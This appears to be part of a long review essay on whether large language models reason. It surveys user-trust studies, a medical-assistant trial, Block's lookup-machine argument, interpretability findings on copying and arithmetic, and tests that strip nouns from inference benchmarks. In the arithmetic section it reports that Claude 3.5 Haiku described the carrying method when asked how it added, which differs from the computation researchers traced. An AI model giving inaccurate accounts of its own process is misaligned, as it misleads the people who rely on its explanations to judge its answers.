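A person's exam result is also evidence of skills that the exam does not test. For example, someone who can do calculus can almost always add. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* describes an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that this kind of generalisation works for people but not for machines. That may be too strong, because a model's success at one task can be evidence about another. But researchers have to establish the connection by testing models and can't assume it is the same as in people.

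### How people generalise from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from a language model's answers. Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

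For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model trained on the judgements, to predict them fairly well. It predicted that people would revise their view 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Revising more often after a wrong answer would be sensible if the answers came from a person, since someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a harder one.

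The same habits misled people about Llama 2 70B. After it answered an economics question that required a calculation, people were more confident that it could do a piece of plain arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on. Yet when given one scenario about stabbing someone and another about taking away a child's games for skipping school, it failed to pick out which was clearly wrong.

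Such mistakes can make a better model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users correctly see that the first is good only for arithmetic, they will ask it only arithmetic questions, and it will always be right. If they assume that the second can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will be right only two thirds of the time.

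Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight models' answers with people's expectations, as predicted by BERT. When overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally, GPT-4's answers matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.57 out of 1. When they weighted the scores for a cautious user, who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and the much weaker Alpaca 7B came first with 0.392.

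That difference is too small to show that the weaker model would be safer, especially since it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and predicted beliefs. The low scores of all eight models are more informative. At the cautious setting, a model's score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers it gets wrong. A score of 0.38 means people would have given those wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right.

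### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Chatbot users usually see an explanation with each answer, and might be able to use it to judge whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered MMLU questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For the MMLU questions, the researchers recorded the model's choice, then prompted it again to explain that choice. Participants read the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

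The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were right.

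In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Typical long explanations had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when they saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

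Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, and participants might reasonably have expected more. The choice of questions does not explain why longer explanations raised confidence, because the researchers balanced explanation styles across the questions.

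When the researchers selected the cases in which the model's wording matched its confidence, so that it sounded unsure when its confidence was low and sure when it was high, people's estimates were much closer to the truth. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to work out the right answer, even if they suspected that the model was wrong.

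A long, relevant explanation from a person is usually some evidence of understanding, because people find it hard to write one without knowing the subject. But a language model can easily write one for whichever answer it has already chosen.

### A good exam score and a poor medical adviser

People can also fail to get a right answer from a model that could have given it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to respond to medical scenarios as if they were at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

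The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was often an internet search. When the models were given the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and did about equally well at choosing an action.

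In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The right suggestion was hard to spot because only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant.

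Some failures came from the models themselves. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The exam questions did not test whether the models could get the relevant facts from a user. The study does not show that the models reasoned badly about the facts they had.

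All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, did well on cases where it had to request the findings. But when Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the user, the models did better than they had with real people. These results only weakly predicted the results with people, which is a reason to be cautious about simulated consultations.

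### Block's machine

Even a much better test might not show whether a system reasons soundly. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of good behaviour can prove that a system is intelligent, by which he meant roughly that it has thought or reason. He was responding to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One view based on this test held that intelligence is simply the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

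Block imagined a machine that passes an hour-long conversation test without thinking. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking.

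In another of Block's examples, which is closer to an exam, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. Once we know the method, we can't infer anything about Jones's chess ability from the play.

Block accepted that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He claimed only that some ways of producing intelligent behaviour, such as looking up every response, do not count as intelligence. We therefore need to know something about how a system works to judge whether it is intelligent.

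Block argued that the machine only has to be conceivable, so it does not matter if nobody could build it. If intelligence simply meant the ability to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, so conceiving of one is enough to refute that definition. The objection that nobody could build it rests on the number of possible conversations. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

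The objection is stronger against the idea that real systems might work this way. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a reply that several critics had made to a related thought experiment. They argued that a compact, efficient program that could hold such a conversation could not be a giant table, and that to explain its ability we would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson found this reply extremely interesting but was reluctant to conclude that efficiency separates having a mind from lacking one. Block had already answered a similar proposal by pointing out that anyone who adds an efficiency condition has accepted the main point, that the internal process matters.

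Language models are compact in this sense, since GPT-3's parameters could not hold even a tiny fraction of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A lookup table that passes the Turing test is physically impossible. But most benchmarks are far smaller than an open conversation, and a lookup table that passes a published exam would fit on any phone. MMLU's answer key would take up about four kilobytes, and the text of its questions would add only a few megabytes.

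New questions are a better defence against lookup. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12, which can't supply the answer to 13 × 12. Millière and Buckner treat the idea that language models are mere lookup machines as a null hypothesis. In the second part of their survey, they conclude that it is broadly false, because models develop complex internal mechanisms for difficult tasks. That still doesn't show that a particular answer came from sound reasoning, since a model that has learned to add whenever it sees "altogether" can also answer new questions.

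### Why a failed test can also mislead

Neither passing nor failing a test proves whether a model can reason. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the right form, and they get lost in sentences with too many nested clauses because their memory is limited. Neither failure means that they don't know English grammar.

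Psychologists have often had to separate the two. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but in experiments they stared longer at an object that appeared to float than at one resting on a surface. They evidently expected the floating object to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands well.

Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not have the right vocal tract for speech, so their failure to speak is weak evidence that they can't learn a language. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught it American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that the ability itself was missing.

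Firestone wrote mainly about image recognition, but some failures of language models are similar. GPT-4 seemed unable to recognise a faux pas until researchers asked which of two explanations was more likely. However, almost any failure could be excused as a problem of performance, so the excuse is worth taking seriously only if someone can identify the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds, as researchers did with GPT-4.

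Comparing models with people also requires an accurate view of how well people reason. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, believable conclusions mislead people as well as models, so anyone who says this mistake shows that a model can't reason would have to say the same of people.

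### What evidence beyond a score would count

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define reasoning as a process of drawing conclusions from available information. Accuracy measures only the result of that process. Psychologists sometimes study the process in people by asking them to think aloud. For language models, Mondorf and Plank recommend looking at the written steps, at how answers respond to changes in the question, and at what happens inside the network. They concluded that the models they reviewed, GPT-4 and earlier, tended to rely on surface patterns, but the review came out before reasoning models were common.

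The MMLU question about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 can illustrate four kinds of evidence. The answer is 76.

**Sound reasoning should still work when the problem changes.** If the list ends at 101 instead, the answer should be 77. If it runs from 37 to 112, the answer should still be 76. A model that has memorised "76" will fail the first version, and a model that subtracts without adding 1 will fail both. A model needs to pass many such variations, including ones with different wording or irrelevant details, because a single success could be luck. Even then, it might be using a shortcut that happens to work on all of them.

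If a model's intermediate steps are all correct, its written argument is sound, and for a mathematical proof that may be all the reader needs. Correct steps are weaker evidence that the model reasoned soundly, because it may not have used the written argument to reach its answer.

To test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps, researchers can change the 75 in its working to 74 and let it continue. If it then answers 75, it was probably using the number it had written. If it still answers 76, it may have got the answer some other way, or it may have corrected the mistake. Even if the answer does depend on the steps, they may not be sound, since an answer can depend completely on a bad argument.

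For this question, the kind of internal mechanism Berti and colleagues ask for would be the parts of the network that compute the difference and add one. Finding them could show whether the model uses a general method or a collection of shortcuts, even when both give the same answers. But a mechanism like the one Yang and colleagues found, which works on short artificial sequences, might play no part when the same model answers a law question. Researchers would have to look for it there too.

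## How can a model without a reasoning component give right answers?

Language models reach right answers in at least three ways. They can recall a fact stored in their parameters, combine many partial rules, or work through intermediate steps internally before producing the first word of a reply. The mechanisms behind all three develop during training, some of them abruptly.

### How models learn to copy

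Zhao and colleagues had shown that models of the same size can differ in whether they learn a task, depending on the random seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated when in training these differences arise and what changes inside the model. They studied five sizes of Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training.

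Baherwani and colleagues mainly tested repetition. The model received a string that ended in 9, then the same string without the 9, and had to predict the missing token. They counted the task as learned once 9 became the most probable next token. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed.

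Within a single training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, usually within less than 1% of the run. Probability is a continuous measure, so the strict scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised cannot have produced this jump.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head has an attention pattern, which sets how much it takes from each earlier token. Just before the jump, two of the important heads took information almost evenly from all earlier tokens. Just after it, each had a pattern that the task required. One took information from the immediately preceding token, and the other from the place in the first string that the model had to copy.

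To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint that had failed. They replaced one head's attention pattern at a time with the pattern that head had at the next checkpoint on the same text, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together. The earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance without any change to its parameters. It was evidently already close to doing the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

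This test succeeded partly because the researchers had selected heads that raised the probability of that particular answer. The overlap between the heads they selected for different strings is more convincing evidence. In the 410-million-parameter models, an average of about six of the 16 heads selected for one string were also among the 16 selected for another, several times more than expected by chance. In one model, however, only two heads overlapped.

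Artificial tasks helped explain why such patterns are hard to learn. In one, the input was 16 random bits, and each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits added up to an odd or an even number. The loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped sharply whenever the model found the right three bits for one of the outputs. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the heads towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the task almost at once. With 32 input bits and no bias, it learned almost none of the versions of the task within 10,000 training steps. Giving the model more heads improved its results, possibly because each head searches separately for a useful pattern. This could be why larger language models tend to learn earlier.

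All the Pythia models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. It is still unknown whether more advanced abilities appear in the same way.

The heads from the repetition task closely resemble the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose a text contains the word "attention", which the model splits into "atten" and "tion". When "atten" appears again, a previous-token head has already recorded in the numbers for "tion" that "atten" came before it. An induction head in a later layer finds the token with this record and makes the model more likely to produce "tion" again. In general, if B followed A earlier in the text, the mechanism predicts B the next time A appears.

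The mechanism works even on random sequences of tokens, which the model can't have memorised. But Niu and colleagues later found that models complete such sequences less reliably when the tokens are rare in the training data (cited in Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025, *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*). The mechanism is therefore close to a general rule, but it still depends partly on what the model has read.

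### When does an ability count as emergent?

Berti and colleagues' demand for a compact internal mechanism comes from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. Their standard comes from physics. To predict how water flows, an engineer needs quantities such as its pressure and total mass, but not the position of every molecule. An ability of a language model is emergent in this sense only if a few internal variables can explain and predict the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

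1. Adding components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation has its own description.
3. The system forms compressed representations and makes use of them.
4. It develops new basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
5. What it acquires on one task helps it with different tasks.

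They ask for internal evidence because training adjusts every parameter to fit a huge amount of human text, and may in effect have programmed in the ability piece by piece. A program can be useless until someone adds its final loop, but its sudden success would not be emergence. The jump on the repetition task is somewhat similar, because the model needed both heads to succeed. By this standard, the simple mechanism is better evidence of emergence than the jump.

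Krakauer and colleagues found the evidence incomplete for every kind of emergence claim they reviewed, but thought some cases promising. In one, a network's loss dropped as it acquired an internal representation of syntax. In another, OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. However, another study suggested that this representation was a large collection of heuristics, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to predict moves.

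The symbolic mechanisms that Yang and colleagues found come closest to meeting the standard. A few variables, the roles A and B, largely predict what the model will do, whichever tokens fill them. Berti and colleagues report that the same three stages appeared in three model families, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and on letter-string and verbal analogies as well as the original patterns. Four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust version of the first stage and did badly on the pattern task. Copying by induction heads is another good candidate, although the simple rule doesn't fully account for the effect of rare tokens.

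Showing that a model contains the relevant information is not enough to explain how it gives right answers. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia text and tested whether they had learned to represent who did what to whom in a sentence. With the main layers of their largest model fixed, they extracted answers that scored 44.7 out of 100. An untrained network scored 26.1, and fine-tuning the whole model raised the score to 65.8. Ordinary training had therefore supplied part of the ability. But larger models spread the information more widely through the network, which makes a compact description harder to find.

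### Stored facts and learned procedures

A model can name the world's tallest mountain if it stored that fact in its parameters during training. It might answer a mathematical question the same way, by retrieving a solution it saw in training. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by estimating which training documents most affected a model's answers.

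The exact way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions give an estimate instead:

influence of document x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's loss on document x, f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and ∇ denotes how each changes with the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. Giving document x slightly more weight in training would shift the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(x), and the dot product of that shift with ∇f gives the effect on the answer.

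Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions covered simple equations, slopes of lines and two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the models wrote out their working.

For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer among those documents only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The absence of answers from the sample can't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained results of individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

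The influential documents often demonstrated a method. One document that influenced the slope questions contained a JavaScript function that calculated (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Documents explaining how to find a slope were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying procedural knowledge (knowledge of how to do something) learned from many examples.

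The sample covered only part of the training text, so the models could have been retrieving answers from rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the documents they found were so relevant and simple subtraction should not depend on rare texts. The study was also limited to kinds of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and it ignored the influence of fine-tuning. With the larger model, the top documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. This was the opposite of what the researchers might have expected, although it may have been noise.

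According to Berti and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between facts and mathematics using a different method. They compared the Pythia models' probabilities with how often related phrases occurred together in the training text. The two were correlated on TriviaQA's trivia questions, more strongly in larger models, but on the GSM8K word problems the correlation weakened as models grew.

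Models can also benefit from learning procedures without facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short initial phase of training on abstract, algorithmic data improved later training on ordinary language, code and mathematics.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

A model that has learned the order of the steps in a calculation still has to get the result of each step. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any intermediate steps.

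Researchers tested which parts of the model affected the answer by replacing each part's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different arithmetic problem. A few attention heads brought the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where the feedforward layers produced the result. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to explain most of the model's performance.

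Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more probable. Others respond to a feature of one of the inputs, such as whether the first number is even. No single rule determines the answer, but together they usually raise the probability of the right number the most. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a third rule could pick out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

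They could match 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this sort. When they switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other sums. The model also had matching rules for the sums it got wrong, but they gave the right answer too little support.

The model had therefore neither memorised every sum nor learned the column method taught in schools, which works for numbers of any length. Its method also fits badly with Krakauer and colleagues' standard, because a description involving thousands of neurons with different rules is hardly compact. In Pythia-6.9B the rules built up gradually during training, whereas the changes in Baherwani and colleagues' copying task were sudden. But all these models read each number up to some limit as a single token, and a model that reads one digit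 at a time might learn something closer to the column method.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a more orderly combination of partial results in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, and what amounts to a memorised addition table to establish that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1 rather than the method the researchers had traced.

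The component that handles 6 + 9 is also active in texts that are not obviously about arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model may have memorised this entry in its addition table, but it can use the entry in texts very different from a written sum.

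### Intermediate steps inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for multi-step reasoning. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's feedforward layers, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how these features affected one another on a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or strengthening the same features in the original model.

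Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas became active, although the prompt never mentions Texas, which suggests that the model wasn't just repeating a memorised sentence. These features, together with others for capitals, made "Austin" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

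The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step that the model did not write down. The model also used a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time. Huang and Chang had cited trouble linking memorised facts as a reason to doubt that models reason. The Dallas example shows that a model can link such facts, but not how often it succeeds.

In a medical example with a similar structure, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active, although the prompt did not name the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders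 it had also represented. In another case, which involved possible heart failure, the researchers could not tell whether the model had actually compared the possible diagnoses.

A model can probably combine these routes. In Ruis and colleagues' experiment, a model solved (7 − 4) × 7 by writing 7 − 4 = 3 and then 3 × 7 = 21. It could have learned the order of the steps from worked examples and obtained each result with rules like those in Llama3-8B.

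### What these methods can miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those cases, they say they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their substitute only approximates the original, so a path through it might not exist in the real model. The most convincing evidence is therefore how the original model's answers changed when they tested it directly.

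Their method also leaves attention patterns unexplained. It takes them as given from the original model, so it can show what the model did with a piece of information but not why an attention head retrieved that piece rather than another. Ruis and colleagues likewise ignored the parameters of the attention layers when they estimated a document's influence. But Baherwani and colleagues found that attention patterns were the obstacle in learning to copy. Both accounts could therefore be missing an important part of how a model selects information.

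Researchers also tend to find the kinds of rules they think to look for. Nikankin and colleagues defined their heuristics after inspecting the neurons, and the remaining 9% followed no pattern they could identify. Researchers could easily overlook a procedure spread across many neurons if no single neuron had a meaning that a person would recognise.

### Are emergent abilities just in-context learning?

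Sheng Lu and colleagues (2023) varied the prompts they gave to models and argued that apparent emergent abilities come from in-context learning, together with memory and knowledge of language. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from four families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two. The exceptions were a test of Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words, which depends on a feel for the forms of language.

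Models fine-tuned to follow instructions can do many tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues thought these models might be using in-context learning, with the instruction in place of examples. In about 1,000 experiments, the tasks that fine-tuned models could do from instructions overlapped heavily with those that other models could do from examples. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but the easier tasks would probably have appeared in both groups even without one.

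Harish Tayyar Madabushi, who worked on that study, later developed the idea with Torgbi and Bonial under the name "context-directed extrapolation". On this view, a model extends patterns from its training data, and the prompt determines which patterns it uses. For example, given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12 instead of the usual 11, because the examples add one to each sum. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues therefore reject the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that only produce statistically likely text.

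But they also deny that this is advanced reasoning. They argue that the person who wrote the prompt has already found the relevant generalisation and shown it in the examples, and the model only has to follow it. If the training data contains nothing suitable, or the prompt fails to point to it, the model makes something up. They think reasoning models are guided more effectively but work in fundamentally the same way.

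Berti and colleagues object that Lu and colleagues tested old models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, later scored 96.4% on GSM8K. This is a good reason not to apply the findings to current models without new tests. But the higher scores do not refute the explanation, since a newer model might simply have better memory and in-context learning.

A more basic problem with context-directed extrapolation is that almost anything a trained model does could count as extending patterns from its training data, so the theory excludes little unless it limits how far the model can extend them. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues propose one limit, that in-context learning can't produce advanced reasoning of a kind the user hasn't clearly demonstrated. If that limit applied to current models, it would be hard to explain how they have proved results in research mathematics that no user knew how to prove.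 Even in the small example, the model has to make an inductive inference from two altered sums to work out that the rule is to add one.

### Which of these routes count as reasoning?

Mondorf and Plank define reasoning as a process of drawing conclusions from available information. This definition excludes simple recall. A model that has stored "Austin" as the capital of Texas does not infer the answer when asked, but it can still use the stored fact as a premise.

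The Dallas example is the strongest candidate for reasoning. Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. That argument is sound. Replacing Texas with California changed the answer, as it should if the model was using the middle step. But the argument has only two steps, and a shortcut also contributed to the answer, which weakens the case for calling it reasoning.

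The two-path addition can also be a valid argument. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the sum of 36 and 59 is somewhere from 88 to 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. The conclusion must be right if the estimate is accurate enough, even though people are taught to add differently.

The bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B is harder to classify. Its rules respond to real properties of the numbers, and together they support the answer, much as several symptoms can support a diagnosis. That could count as reasoning in the looser sense that applies outside deduction. But subtraction has a method that always works, and the model instead adds up partial support, which sometimes favours the wrong number. This can reasonably be called a weak form of inference, but it would be misleading to say that the model has worked out the answer as a careful student would.

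Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard for calling a model intelligent. A calculator contains many efficient methods, they point out, but it can't draw analogies between them or adapt one to a new kind of problem. To them, intelligence means solving a wide range of problems with a few adaptable ideas. Their standard applies to a system's abilities as a whole, while soundness applies to a single argument. A model could therefore reason soundly about Dallas without meeting their standard. It could also use a sound method for one pair of facts and a memorised phrase for the next.

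## What happens when the test questions are changed?

If a model reasons soundly, its score should stay about the same after a change such as new names in a word problem, but fall when the questions lose information that the answers depend on. Researchers test both kinds of change. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that a model can seem to do well on a task while its results vary with minor changes, which is harder to notice than plain failure.

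A model may break this pattern because the test is contaminated, meaning that the questions or answers were in its training data and it memorised them. The questions may also contain shortcuts, which are surface cues that give away the answer. Newly written questions help to tell these explanations apart:

| Source of the original score | New questions with the same cues | New questions without the cues |
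|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Score falls | Score falls |
| Shortcuts | Score holds | Score falls |
| Reasoning | Score holds | Score holds |

The table assumes that the new questions are no harder than the old ones. If they are harder, the score may fall even if the model was reasoning, so researchers need a separate measure of difficulty, such as how well people do on both sets. Real results are rarely as clear-cut as those in the table, because a model can get different questions right for different reasons.

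### Removing the nouns

In a language-inference test, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing is right 33% of the time. Suppose the premise is "The museum opened a new gallery in March" and the hypothesis is "The museum has never opened a gallery". Removing the nouns leaves "The opened a new in" and "The has never opened a". A reader can no longer tell what the sentences are about, but "never" still suggests a contradiction.

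That guess works well on MNLI, a widely used benchmark of this kind. The people paid to write its hypotheses often contradicted a premise just by adding a word such as "not" or "never". For a later benchmark, ANLI, writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer such cues.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed the nouns from both benchmarks and tested eight large language models, along with RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model fine-tuned for the task. They calculated how much of its above-chance performance each model kept:

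R = 100 × (s_changed − c) / (s_original − c)

RoBERTa's score on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. Its margin over the score expected by chance fell from 54.5 points to 39.5, so it kept 72% of that margin.

The systems that answered directly all kept 36% to 72% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

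Raw accuracy would have been misleading for some models, because removing nouns made them favour a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items. It kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its preference for that label.

MNLI is old and many websites have copies of it, so the models might have memorised it. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for exact 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. The data contained the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round, but only 21% of those in MNLI. If exposure to the text kept a model's score from falling, scores should have fallen less on ANLI. Within each benchmark, scores also fell about as much on items whose premises were in the data as on the rest.

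The evidence for shortcuts was better. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses labelled 54% of MNLI correctly. Removing nouns hurt the performance of Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models less on the items this classifier got right than on the rest. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", performance fell more on those items. The other five models did not consistently show this pattern on MNLI.

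The most direct test used 368 new items, based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, so no model could have memorised them. Two language models that were not in the study wrote most of the hypotheses, and 14 volunteers checked the labels. Of these items, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known cues. The rest paired sentences from different versions of the same article. The models kept these shares of their above-chance performance:

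| Change to the text | MNLI-style items | Items without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were missing. The seven that took the second test showed the opposite pattern on it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore attribute the robustness on MNLI to shortcuts rather than memorisation.

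The models may not have been limited to shortcuts, since they scored 93% to 98% on the new items without the cues when all the words were in place. But MNLI can't distinguish a model that draws the inference from one that relies on a word such as "never". The new items have weaknesses too, since most were labelled by only one volunteer each, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. The contamination checks cannot rule out that commercial models, whose training data is secret, had memorised parts of MNLI.

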